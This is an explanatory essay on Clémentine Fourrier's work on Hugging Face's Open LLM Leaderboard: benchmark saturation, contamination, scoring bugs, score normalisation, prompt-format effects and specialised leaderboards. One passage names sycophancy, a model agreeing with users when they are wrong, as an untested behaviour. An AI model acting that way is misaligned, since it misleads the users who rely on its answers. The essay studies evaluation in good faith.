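# Clémentine Fourrier on the limits of leaderboards for judging model capability

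## Who is Clémentine Fourrier, and what was the Open LLM Leaderboard?

Clémentine Fourrier is a French AI researcher who led the evaluation of language models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. From 2023 to 2025 she and a small team maintained the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table that ranked thousands of these models by their test scores. She prefers such tables to rankings based on user votes or on the judgments of other AI models. She also thinks a single ranking score is a weak guide to what a model can do, and tells engineers to test models on their own task before choosing one.

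Fourrier started out in geology. On *Benchmarks 201* (2024), an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, she said that she was bad at rocks and good at computer science, and that machine learning is an experimental science too, even if people like to call it pure mathematics. She worked as a software engineer from 2015 to 2019, then took a PhD at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, with the thesis *Neural Approaches to Historical Word Reconstruction* (2022). Hugging Face hired her to train models on graphs (networks of linked points). The team dropped that project after six months, and she turned to evaluation, which none of her colleagues had taken up. The software they wrote for their own tests became lighteval, a library for running evaluations. Her team also maintains the evaluation guidebook, a manual on testing language models.

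It is unclear whether she still holds the post. On her personal page as of December 2025, Fourrier described herself as leading Hugging Face's evaluation work, and her Hugging Face profile, *Clémentine Fourrier*, still named the company in June 2026. But LLMpeople's *Clémentine Fourrier*, a third-party directory entry last reviewed in March 2026, dates the role to 2023–2025.

### A table for checking published scores

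A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) of an open model, such as Meta's Llama 3. GPT-4 is a closed model, which people can use only through OpenAI's service.

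The Open LLM Leaderboard began in 2023, when Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, then Hugging Face's reinforcement learning team, wanted to compare their results with published ones but couldn't. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024), papers and marketing releases gave scores without reproducible code, usually using a prompt or set-up tuned to give the model its best chance. So the two evaluated a batch of models by hand, under one set-up, and posted the results. Outside users adopted the table enthusiastically, and after a month and a half Fourrier and the engineer Nathan Habib took it over to turn it into a proper service.

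For the first tests, Beeching and Tunstall chose those that appeared in every major paper. This made sense for checking other people's numbers, but it meant the leaderboard began with tests researchers already used, before anyone had asked which abilities users cared about. The team took up that question later, when it added tests after talking to the community, and again in June 2024, when it replaced the whole set.

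| Version | Benchmark | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One (May 2023 to June 2024) | ARC | Answer grade-school science questions |
| | HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene |
| | MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
| | TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common online falsehoods |
| | Winogrande | Solve commonsense puzzles meant to trip models up |
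| | GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems in several steps |
| Two (from June 2024) | MMLU-Pro | Answer harder, expert-reviewed questions with ten choices instead of four |
| | GPQA | Answer PhD-level science questions that laypeople find very hard |
| | MuSR | Solve murder mysteries and other puzzles of about 1,000 words |
| | MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest of a set of high-school competition problems |
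| | IFEval | Follow exact instructions, such as including a given keyword |
| | BBH | Handle 23 mixed tasks in reasoning, language and world knowledge |

Fourrier's case for the leaderboard is that it tested every model on the same questions in the same order, with the same version of the same software. If a company announces the best model ever, she told Latent Space, "we will actually evaluate it, and we will give you a number." Developers didn't pay for the evaluations, which ran at the lowest priority on Hugging Face's research cluster, using time that would otherwise have gone to waste. At the public price she quoted, about $100 an hour for a suitable machine, evaluating a model with 7 billion parameters would have cost about $200 and one with 70 billion about $2,000, which is a lot for an amateur.

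Identical conditions make scores comparable but don't guarantee that they are fair. In version one, the software cut off every model's answers to GSM8K problems at the first colon, which lowered the scores of wordy models. Several models from the Chinese company 01.AI scored 0 on the test for this reason and later did decently on much harder mathematics. A similar fault led the team to scrap DROP, a test it had added to version one. The software ended answers at a full stop, so decimal numbers lost the digits after the point. Because the set-up was public and uniform, people could trace a strange score to its cause. For version two, the team spent about a month running the candidate tests on a wide range of models before launch.

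### Why version one wore out

By 2024 the first set of tests had three problems. One was saturation, which happens when models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. On MMLU most leading models had reached the high 80s out of 100, about human level, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

Another problem was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or near copies of them. Developers had included material from GSM8K and TruthfulQA in some data sets used to teach models to follow instructions, so a model could score well on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems because it had already seen them. Alina Lozovskaia, another of the maintainers, said in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that researchers had no well-established algorithm for detecting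 contamination, and the team got a lot of help from users who flagged suspicious results.

Several research groups also found mistakes in MMLU's official answers. Fourrier argues that a model that beats human test-takers on MMLU has "learned to predict very wrong stuff," because humans, who score in the 80s, lose some points on questions where they are right and the answer key is wrong.

She puts this too strongly. Beating humans on MMLU can mean that a model has learned the test's mistakes, but that is the likely explanation only near the top of the scale. Suppose 5 in every 100 answers in the key are wrong. A model that knows everything and answers truthfully then scores 95, and one that scores 98 has reproduced some of the errors, most likely because it saw them in training. A score below 95 doesn't support that inference, because a model can beat the human score just by knowing more law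 and chemistry than the people who took the test.

Scores fell sharply on the new tests. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the first ranking of version two with an average of 43.02 out of 100. Some models moved by as many as 50 places, and the hosts of Latent Space thought the most likely reason was that developers had overfitted them to the old tests or contaminated their training data. That is probably part of the reason, but Hugging Face also noticed that chat models often did worse on the MATH problems than the models they came from, apparently because they gave wordy answers to a test that requires a very specific output format. A high score on GSM8K and a low one on MATH could therefore be a result of cheating or just of wordy answers.

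Fourrier expected the second set of benchmarks to become less useful too. Asked what would happen once models had mastered MMLU-Pro, she said the team would make a version three. She said some of the decline would come from contamination and gaming, and a lot of it from tests becoming too easy.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic disciplines, have since risen in the same way. When Phan and colleagues published it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some of the gain comes from the newer model's use of tools, but the best reported score still went from near zero to almost three-quarters in under two years.

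### What a high rank was worth

Because people trusted the leaderboard, a place near the top became worth money. Start-ups wrote to Fourrier's team to say that their rank had got them a funding round. She rightly presents this as a sign of how widely people used the leaderboard, but the prospect of funding also gave start-ups a reason to game it.

Hugging Face also found that the community made little use of many of the models it had evaluated, including some ranked at the top. Several of these came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and merging (combining the weights of existing models into a new one). People mostly used new base models from well-funded developers, plus a few good chat models. In version two, the team therefore added a hand-picked list of notable models and let users vote on which submissions to evaluate first.

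In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues looked for a less visible drawback. Developers on Hugging Face describe their models on pages called model cards, which have a section for risks, biases and limitations. The researchers checked which cards had that section filled in, ignoring placeholder text. Their abstract gives the sample as 7,902 projects, but the analysis covers 7,092. The second figure must be correct, since 7,093 models had the necessary data and the researchers dropped one outlier.

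Across the whole sample, developers who reported some evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of documenting risks. But among the 789 models that were also on version one of the leaderboard, higher scores were associated with less documentation of risks. After the researchers controlled for factors such as model size, team size and number of attempts, a rise of one standard deviation in the average score was associated with a 53.4% fall in the odds of documenting risks. That corresponds to a drop from the group's average rate of 8.7% to about 4%.

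This is decent evidence that the people with the highest-ranked models wrote less about risks, but weaker evidence that the leaderboard made them careless. Only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk section, so the estimate depends on few cases. The sample also leaves out the large majority of entrants, mainly because they hadn't released usable information on their training data. Leaderboard models documented risks slightly more often than the wider sample did (8.7% against 7.9%). And a regression of this kind can't separate the effect of competing from existing differences in the people who compete hardest.

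### The SemiAnalysis criticism and the retirement

Within months of the leaderboard's launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis had accused Hugging Face of tricking open-source developers into building models that were "useless for real usage." Nathan Lambert quotes the attack at length in his reply, Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* (2023). In a later interview, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, called the tests cruder than the SAT, the American college entrance exam. He said people were training models on the answers to TruthfulQA and then announcing that they had matched GPT-4. He wanted Hugging Face to take the leaderboard down or make the tests much harder.

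Lambert, who worked on the leaderboard in its early days and says openly that he is biased, grants that the complaint about the tests has some truth in it. His main point is that the leaderboard's basic evaluation helped people find good models. Hugging Face hosted a huge number of models, and a good one from an unknown developer could get almost no downloads. Companies that built on open models knew the scores were imperfect and could run their own tests. The raw evaluation data were public, and users checked them closely, even plotting MMLU scores against model size to look for outliers. When a company boasted about narrowly taking first place, Lambert blamed the company's messaging.

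The little-used models at the top of the table support both sides of this dispute. If few people adopted them, few users were fooled, as Lambert thought. But their makers had put real work into climbing a ranking with models that hardly anybody wanted, which is close to what SemiAnalysis alleged. Low use is normal for models on the site, though. Chakraborti and colleagues found that only 5.46% of 456,545 ready-to-use projects had gone into any application there. Lambert's argument is weakest in its list of who read the leaderboard. He names AI companies, smaller firms, independent researchers and curious onlookers, and doubts that any of them were seriously misled. He leaves out investors, some of whom were paying for rank, by Fourrier's account.

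Hugging Face eventually did both things Patel had asked for, making the tests harder in June 2024 and retiring the leaderboard in March 2025. Counts of the models evaluated by then differ slightly. Fourrier put version one at 7,400, while Chakraborti and colleagues counted 7,173 unique and complete entries. For the two versions together, Fourrier gives 11,000 or slightly more, as does her team in Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. That fits the results tables, which have about 7,260 rows for version one, in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, and 4,580 for version two. The figure of 13,000 beside the leaderboard's name on the team's page seems to be a count of likes.

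Ben Burtenshaw of Hugging Face, who posted the news on 14 March 2025, pointed readers to leaderboards run by other groups and argued that sharing the work would last longer than relying on one company. One user replied angrily that the replacements included only the big providers' models, so people who trained their own now had nowhere to measure them. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes how Hugging Face has since begun to support individual benchmarks directly on its site.

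## Why does Fourrier think one score says little about what a model can do?

Harder tests dealt with saturation and contamination for a while, but Fourrier has a more basic doubt that would apply even to a new test no model had seen. A benchmark score is a result on one set of questions, but people usually read it as a fact about an ability, such as reasoning, and assume that the questions represent that ability well.

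Hugging Face says in the current edition of its evaluation guidebook, *What is model evaluation about?*, that nobody can yet say a given model is the best at any complex ability. They can only say that it is the best on particular samples of a particular task "that we hope are a good proxy for this capability, without any guarantee." A proxy is a measurable task that stands in for a broader ability nobody can measure directly.

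Fourrier shares the credit for the guidebook's 2024 edition, Hugging Face's *The LLM Evaluation guidebook*, with "The Hugging Face Community", but she has made the same argument under her own name. On one of the last slides of a talk, *Panorama of LM evaluations* (2025), she wrote that it is hard to make sure a test is a good proxy for a capability.

The mathematics test in version two of the leaderboard, for example, has 1,324 competition problems. A high score is strong evidence that a model can solve those problems in the required format. It is decent evidence about competition problems in general and weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole. It is even weaker evidence about logic and reasoning, for which researchers have often used mathematics tests as a proxy.

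A score also depends partly on luck in which problems are in the set. For a model that gets half of 1,324 problems right, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. With 100 questions, which Hugging Face gives as the usual minimum, it is about 10 points. The guidebook recommends publishing such margins with every score.

Hugging Face is even more sceptical about measuring "intelligence". People tend to redefine the word whenever a model reaches an ability they had thought was uniquely human. Existing definitions also assume a human or an animal, and probably won't transfer to models. The guidebook also calls intelligence a useless target, because developers should aim for models that are good at well-defined jobs such as accounting. That point is about what people should build, and it could be right even if a good test of general intelligence existed. The point about human definitions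 matters more for measurement. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do other things that lawyers do, but evaluators have to check whether a model that passes can do them too.

### What an average hides

A general leaderboard adds another step, because it averages scores from different tests. These scores don't all start from the same place. Random guessing gets about 50 out of 100 on a test with two choices per question, and about 0 on a generative test, where the model has to write its own answer. Version one ignored this and averaged the raw scores. Version two used normalised scores, on which guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

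normalised score = 100 × (raw score − random score) / (100 − random score)

Any result below the random score counts as 0. Hugging Face illustrated the change with two weak models, A and B. It rounded the figures loosely, so the table gives recalculated ones.

| | Generative test | Two-choice test, raw | Two-choice test, normalised | Raw average | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
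| Model B | 10 | 40 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

Model A leads on the raw average and model B on the normalised one. The normalised order seems right, since A did no better than guessing, while B solved a tenth of the generative problems. But B leads only because normalised scores can't fall below 0. Without that floor, B's 40 would become −20, its average would be −5, and A would lead again. Hugging Face treats the 40 as an unlucky guesser's score, which is plausible for a short test. On 100 two-choice questions, a guesser gets 40 or fewer right about 3% of the time. On 1,000 questions, a score of 40% would almost never be luck, and would be a reason to look for a fault in the model or the test.

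Normalising also changes how much each test counts. Above the random score, one extra raw point is worth 2 normalised points on a two-choice test, about 1.3 on a four-choice test and 1 on a generative test. Normalising changed which two tests looked hardest, from MATH and MMLU-Pro by raw score to MATH and GPQA by normalised score. GPQA tests PhD-level science, and most models did little better on it than guessing.

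Even a well-made average can hide a serious weakness. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second in the first ranking of version two of the leaderboard, with an average score of 36.67, but it scored 4.92 on GPQA. The base model that Meta fine-tuned to make it scored 19.67. GPQA questions have four choices, so these normalised scores mean that the fine-tuned model got about 29% of the questions right and the base model about 40%.

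Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. Wordy answers lowered chat models' scores in mathematics, but they probably don't explain the result here, because the leaderboard scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities models gave to the choices, without asking them to write out answers. Whatever the cause, someone who wanted a model for science had good reason to look at the base version, and couldn't have known that from the ranking.

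An average is the wrong summary for some uses. For medicine or public chatbots, Hugging Face advises measuring the worst performance a user will get.

### How the testing method moves the score

The score on a single test also depends on the prompt format, the exact wording and layout of the question. Fourrier told Latent Space that her team had tried several formats on MMLU and seen scores vary by 30 points out of 100, which she called "insane". The shortest format contained only the question, and the software checked which possible answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation. The fullest also listed the choices, each with a letter in parentheses, and most models did best with it. In her view the two formats have the same content, because a model that has learned the answer should give it the highest probability in both.

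The guidebook reports a smaller effect, with equivalent prompts changing the same model's score by up to 7 points. These prompts can differ by as little as a full stop after the letter A. The 30-point range is wider because it includes prompts that leave out the answer choices.

Fourrier is wrong to treat those prompts as equivalent. A model that can see four choices can compare them and rule some out, which is a different task from producing an answer without them. The guidebook lists the two as separate types of task and notes that models learn to handle lettered choices only after a lot of training. So 7 points is the better estimate of how much layout matters. That is a large difference on one test, but it moves an average of six tests by only 1 or 2 points, and the leader in the first ranking of version two was more than 6 points ahead. Layout could easily reorder models with similar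 scores, but it is unlikely to have decided first place.

The leaderboard used the same format for every model, but a format can suit one model better than another. Hugging Face found that Llama 3.1 models reached correct answers on the hard mathematics problems and still scored poorly. The models had adapted so closely to the format of GSM8K, the grade-school test, that they didn't switch to the new format even when the prompt included examples.

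The tester also has to decide how to read the answer. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the software can either compare the probabilities a model gives to each choice or let the model write an answer and check the text. Fourrier's example is a model that should reply A, B, C or D but writes "cat". The model is wrong if the software checks the text, but may well get the point if the software compares probabilities. Her team chose probabilities for multiple-choice tests because they take much less computation, though according to the guidebook this makes small models look slightly better than they are.

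Scoring mistakes did more damage than any of these choices. DROP, a reading test that the team removed from version one, asks models to count, sort or calculate using facts in a passage. It had other problems besides lost decimals. In a post on the problem, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the team reported that the overwhelming majority of models had scored below 10 out of 100.

Good models also lost points for copying the pattern of the examples in the prompt. After answering, they started to write the next passage and question, and the software read on until the first full stop. The score depended on how closely the model's words matched the correct answer, so every extra word lowered it. In Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user gave the example of Mistral 7B, which correctly answered 10 and then began a passage about the New Orleans Hornets, a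 basketball team. The software didn't even count the 10 as a match, because it didn't recognise a number followed by a line break.

The team estimated that fixing DROP would mean re-running more than half of the examples. Adding DROP and two other tests had already taken eight years of computing time on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs these models, so the team removed DROP from the leaderboard.

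Version two had a similar problem for about eight months. To get credit on MATH, a model had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The software then tried to convert the answer into a mathematical expression and compare it with the official one. It missed correct answers that a model introduced in other words or put in a box, as mathematicians often do. It also couldn't handle many sets and matrices, and it didn't accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

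In February 2025 the team replaced this checker with a better one, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models in version two. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that models gained 61 problems on average, or 4.66 points. The ranking changed because the gains were very uneven. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually put their answers in boxes. The top four models overall kept their places, while some others rose by 200 places or more.

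People read the leaderboard's MATH column to find out about mathematics, but the old scores also depended on whether a model followed the expected format. That can be a useful skill, especially when another program has to read the answer, but the leaderboard already had IFEval to test whether models follow instructions. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a user, SandInTheDunes, asked why one of the Qwen chat models did so much worse in mathematics than its base version. The team replied, correctly, that the chat model didn't follow the format of the examples.

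The team first noticed the fault because Qwen's scores were far below the ones Alibaba had published. Hugging Face had set up the leaderboard because it couldn't reproduce developers' own numbers, but in this case Alibaba's were the better guide.

### What hardly anyone was testing

When Latent Space asked Fourrier in 2024 which benchmark she wished somebody would build, she named three. One would test calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers an 80% probability of being right, about 80 of them are right. Another would test robustness to rewording, since a model shouldn't change its answer when the same question is phrased differently. The last would test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. She hoped to include that test in a third version of the leaderboard, which never appeared.

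Fourrier said that nobody was evaluating calibration, and that nobody tested robustness because it cost too much. This was an exaggeration, since one of the hosts pointed to recent conference papers on models' uncertainty, and Fourrier had cited Anthropic's research on sycophancy earlier in the conversation. But neither version of her leaderboard scored calibration, robustness or sycophancy, so two models with the same average could differ greatly on all three.

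Two models with the same score can differ in robustness. Suppose both get 97% when they see each question once. If the first has an independent 97% chance of being right on every try, it will answer five versions of a question correctly only about 86% of the time. If the second always fails the same 3% of questions and no others, it will still score 97% when it has to get all five versions right. An ordinary benchmark wouldn't show this difference, though users could learn to avoid the questions the second model fails and couldn't predict the first model's errors.

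### The case for a single number

One objection to Fourrier's view is that benchmark scores tend to be correlated. A model that does well in science usually does well in law and mathematics too. If so, one score can capture much of the difference between strong and weak models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, turned this idea into a method. They worked at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, and combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on a single scale. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve links the three. For a test on which guessing scores 0, a standard curve of this kind is:

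score = 100 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units above that scores about 88 and one 2 units below scores about 12. The researchers estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from existing scores. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, because scores from other models that took both an easy test and a hard one show how the two tests compare.

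Single benchmarks can't separate bad models from terrible ones or good models from excellent ones, a problem this method solves. On its scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In simulations, the researchers could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

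Fourrier's team doesn't object in principle to combining benchmarks. In its guidebook, Hugging Face recommends Epoch's research as a way to make a combined test harder and slower to saturate. The team has also relied on the correlation between tests. It became suspicious of DROP because the scores didn't follow the average of four other tests, an average Hugging Face called "a reasonable proxy for overall model performance."

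Scores can correlate strongly across hundreds of models and still be of little help in comparing two similar ones. Much of the correlation comes from the difference between very strong and very weak models. The correlation is usually lower among models of about the same strength, which are the ones a user has trouble choosing between.

Agreement between tests also doesn't prove that any of them predicts performance at work, because they may all leave out the same things. Ho and colleagues accept this, saying that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of the real world, that developers can tune a model to particular tests without improving it generally, and that estimates depend on how people run the tests. They also call the assumption of a single capability number over-simplified. Hugging Face says in *Community Evals* (2026) that some models with excellent scores still can't reliably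 browse the web or write production code. Its evidence is user reports, which are suggestive but aren't measurements.

The single scale is therefore most useful for questions about the whole field, such as how fast the best models are improving. The peculiarities of individual tests and models matter less over 40 tests and 200 models. Fourrier's argument is stronger when the question is whether a particular model can do a particular thing. On a scale like Epoch's, a result such as Llama's 4.92 on GPQA would mostly count as error, the gap between the model's score and the one the curve predicts. A chemist choosing a model would need to know about that error, even though someone tracking the progress of AI could reasonably ignore it.

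## What do specialised and community leaderboards add?

Fourrier advises someone like that chemist to use leaderboards to draw up a shortlist, then choose with a test of their own. She told Latent Space that a general leaderboard shows which model is best across a range of tasks, but "for your use case, you need to test it yourself."

Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* first advises users to compare models of about the same size, since bigger models usually score higher but cost more to run. They should also compare models stored at the same numerical precision, because lower precision makes a model smaller and faster but can make its answers worse. Type matters too, because fine-tuned models do better on particular tasks than base models, and merged models' scores tend to overstate their ability. Users should then read several leaderboards close to their intended use, since a model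 that is good at chess won't necessarily write good poetry.

Fourrier suggests using these tables to pick three or four models that meet the user's needs for speed, cost and ability, then giving each a "vibe check", her term for an informal trial on one's own prompts. For common subjects such as mathematics and code, Hugging Face says in its guidebook that users can usually test just the top-ranked models, since lower-ranked ones are unlikely to work if those fail. For less common subjects, users may have to design their own test.

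For common subjects, the shortcut of trying only a leaderboard's top few models depends on an accurate ranking. While version two of the Open LLM Leaderboard was parsing mathematics answers incorrectly, someone who relied on its MATH column this way could have missed good models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Vibe checks also have limits. Fourrier's example of a rigorous one comes from the Reddit user RavenWolf, who tests models in German on about 15 prompts. For a model that gets half of 15 prompts right, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way. A test that small will expose a model that keeps failing, but it can't tell two good ones apart.

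Hugging Face could have put every kind of test into one leaderboard instead. When a user asked for a coding test in the Hugging Face discussion *Add HumanEval+ benchmark to the leaderboard*, another user, Phil337, objected. Phil337 argued that training a model on large amounts of code makes it much better at coding but worse at everything else, so a coding test would raise the average scores of models that most people shouldn't use.

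The arithmetic is right, since 35 extra points on one test raise a seven-test average by 5. The claim about training on code has held up poorly, since by mid-2024 Fourrier was saying that all models should be able to code a bit. Even if Phil337 was right, the problem comes from averaging, and separate tables avoid it. The leaderboard team replied that many leaderboards for specialised tasks would be best, partly because each new test takes computing time. In *Question*, another user, Enigrand, asked about coding again, and the team said such tests were still too expensive to run.

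Specialised leaderboards can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses in an average. *Hugging Face introduces leaderboards to evaluate model performance and trustworthiness* describes one from Patronus, an AI evaluation start-up, that covers finance, law, customer support and creative writing. The leaderboard ranks models by their average score, so a law firm still has to sort by the law column to see which models score best on law.

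### A leaderboard for Arabic

The Open LLM Leaderboard tested models in English. In May 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, the Arabic AI group 2A2I and Hugging Face launched a separate leaderboard for Arabic. Hugging Face helped adapt lighteval, its testing software, and supplied the template for the table. Fourrier is the third of seven authors in the citation for the Arabic leaderboard's first version and the seventh of nine for its second.

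Many of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard's first tests were translated from English (TII, *Introducing the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard*, 2024). By the second version, the team had concluded that translated tests often contained linguistic mismatches and didn't reflect what Arabic speakers needed. Models had also reached near-perfect scores on some tests (Hugging Face, *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2*, 2025).

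| Test in version one | Origin | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| AlGhafa, 11 data sets | Native Arabic | Kept in part |
| AlGhafa, 11 further data sets | Translated | Dropped, apart from any the team counted as native |
| ACVA, 58 data sets | Native Arabic | Dropped, with signs of saturation |
| MMLU | Translated | Replaced by a human translation and a native Arabic counterpart |
| EXAMS | Translated, according to TII | Kept, and listed among the native tests |

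The native Arabic counterpart to MMLU has almost 15,000 questions from school exams in Arabic-speaking countries. *ArabicMMLU* (2024) tested 35 models on them. Well-known open models such as Llama 2 and Falcon struggled to reach 50%, and the best model built mainly for Arabic scored 62.3%. Version two of the leaderboard also added tests of Arabic grammar and of safety and truthfulness.

An average of English tests can't show any of this, but it might still have led to a similar shortlist. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct led version two of the Arabic leaderboard, ahead of a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and anyone reading the English rankings would have known both model families. The Arabic leaderboard was more informative about choices within a family. Among base models, Alibaba's older Qwen2-72B beat its successor, Qwen2.5-72B.

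The first version also had a bug in one of its main tests, AlGhafa. The software compared the text of the answer choices instead of their positions in the list. Strong models were almost unaffected, but some weak ones lost up to 20 points. Stanford CRFM is better known, but its *HELM Arabic* (2025) also had a bug, which left out the context for questions that depended on it. A correction in June 2026, about six months after publication, changed some scores slightly.

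Fourrier's routine for vetting a benchmark would catch some of these problems. She checks who wrote the questions, whether they were native speakers and whether they were properly paid. She asks what ability the test is supposed to stand for and whether that makes sense, then tries some questions herself. If she has time, she runs a small model and a large one that she knows to be good, and reads their answers. A native speaker who did this would soon notice a bad translation. A scoring bug that mostly hurts weak models is harder to see, because people expect those models to do badly.

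One of the new tests goes against some of Fourrier's own advice. It asks models to answer questions using passages from 40 Arabic books, and a judge model (a language model that marks other models' answers) scores each answer from 0 to 10. Fourrier had told Latent Space that people should stop using judge models, which tend to prefer answers from their own family. She said that anyone who had to use one should ask it to rank answers, never to score them. The judge here is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and Qwen models were competing. But the judge is an open model, as she recommends, so others can repeat the marking, and any favouritism didn't stop Llama from coming first.

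### Two kinds of hallucination

A model hallucinates when it writes something false or something that contradicts the material it was given. In *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) tested 20 open models on 15 tasks and scored these two faults separately. Fourrier, the tenth of the paper's 11 authors, created the leaderboard's first version with Pasquale Minervini of the University of Edinburgh.

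The factuality score measures how well a model answers trivia questions and checks claims without help. The faithfulness score measures how well it sticks to a text or an instruction. In one faithfulness task, the researchers took a passage containing the answer to a question and replaced the answer with a random name of the same kind. A faithful model gives the replacement, even if it learned the original answer in training.

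Someone who wants summaries of contracts needs faithfulness, and someone building a quiz needs factuality. A single average can hide the difference between the two. The base model Mistral-7B and its version fine-tuned to follow instructions both average 47.0, but the base model scored 38.62 for faithfulness and 55.41 for factuality, while the fine-tuned version scored 43.26 and 50.74.

Hong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning involves a trade-off, with models becoming more faithful but not consistently more factual. Their table shows only that the two scores can move separately. Of seven fine-tuned models, three improved on both scores, one got worse on both, and three improved on one but got worse on the other. One of those last three, Vicuna, went against the suggested trade-off, gaining 11.3 points for factuality and losing 0.8 for faithfulness. These results are reason enough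 to report both scores, but seven models are too few to establish a general rule.

Size had a more consistent effect. Larger models usually scored better on both, with bigger gains in factuality, which the researchers think is because larger models memorise more and rely less on the text they are given.

Specialised tests become less useful over time, as general ones do. The factuality score included TruthfulQA, which was already in some developers' training data. *HalluLens* (2025) describes another hallucination leaderboard, from the company Vectara, which measures how often models put unsupported claims into summaries. By December 2024 many of the best models had rates below 5%, and the test was becoming saturated for them. It was still useful for very small models, two of which had rates above 25%.

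### Speed, price and energy

Many users care about things other than correct answers. In May 2024 Hugging Face began hosting a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an outside benchmarking firm, that compares the price and speed of more than 100 model services. The firm measured how long each service took to start answering and how fast the text then arrived. It tested each service eight times a day and reported the median over 14 days.

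Claude 3 Opus cost 300 times as much as Llama 3 8B, according to Hugging Face (2024). Providers charge separately for the text a user sends and the text a model writes, and the leaderboard combines the two prices by assuming that users send three times as much text as the model writes. If a service charges $1 per million tokens (word fragments) sent and $5 per million written, its combined price is (3 × 1 + 5) / 4 = $2. That suits someone who wants short answers about longer documents. Someone who wants long stories from one-line prompts would pay nearly $5 per million tokens, so the usefulness of the combined price depends on the intended use.

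The best choice can also be a combination of models. In Hugging Face's example of a chatbot that answers questions about the news, a cheap model could pull the highlights from dozens of web pages, and an expensive one could then summarise the most relevant. Covering ten times as much text this way would still cost less than having the expensive model read a handful of pages. Hugging Face says the result may also be better, but doesn't report a test.

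At launch, the quality column was the weakest part of the table. It combined users' votes with benchmark scores that developers had reported themselves, and Hugging Face had started its own leaderboard because it distrusted such scores.

In Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025), Fourrier and three colleagues estimated the emissions from running 2,742 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests. They multiplied the time each model took by the power its hardware used and the carbon intensity of the electricity. Bigger models emitted more, as expected, but their scores didn't rise in proportion. The best models averaged around 45, while some community models with fewer than 10 billion parameters reached 35 and emitted less than 5 kg of CO₂ over the whole evaluation.

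More surprisingly, the team claimed that community fine-tunes tended to emit less than the official models they came from, but the detailed comparisons are mixed. Among models with about 70 billion parameters, the official fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 used twice as much energy as the community ones. Smaller models showed no consistent pattern, and the community versions used more energy in two of the four families.

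Some of the difference probably comes from the test. On IFEval, the software gave base models no signal to stop, and Qwen2-72B answered one question with a long string of invented prohibitions ("Do not use any bullet points. Do not use any quotes"). The team notes that contamination could also make a model look efficient, if it saw a question in training and finishes early. The figures are a fair guide to how long each model ran on Hugging Face's machines, but only a rough guide to how much CO₂ it would emit elsewhere.

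### Tests of whole tasks

All these tables report more aspects of a model, but most of their tests still consist of short, separate questions. Fourrier has also worked on tests in which a model must complete a whole task. She is the second author of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that can browse the web, open files and run code. She told Latent Space that almost all earlier tests of this kind had put models in artificial environments with their own commands, which didn't generalise well to the real world. Her team listed things people would expect an assistant to do, then wrote questions that required them.

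GAIA has 466 questions (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, *GAIA*, 2023). One asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients between January and May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The assistant has to find the right trial and read off the number, which is 90. The easiest questions take at most about five steps and one tool. Mid-level questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and the hardest can take any number of steps and tools.

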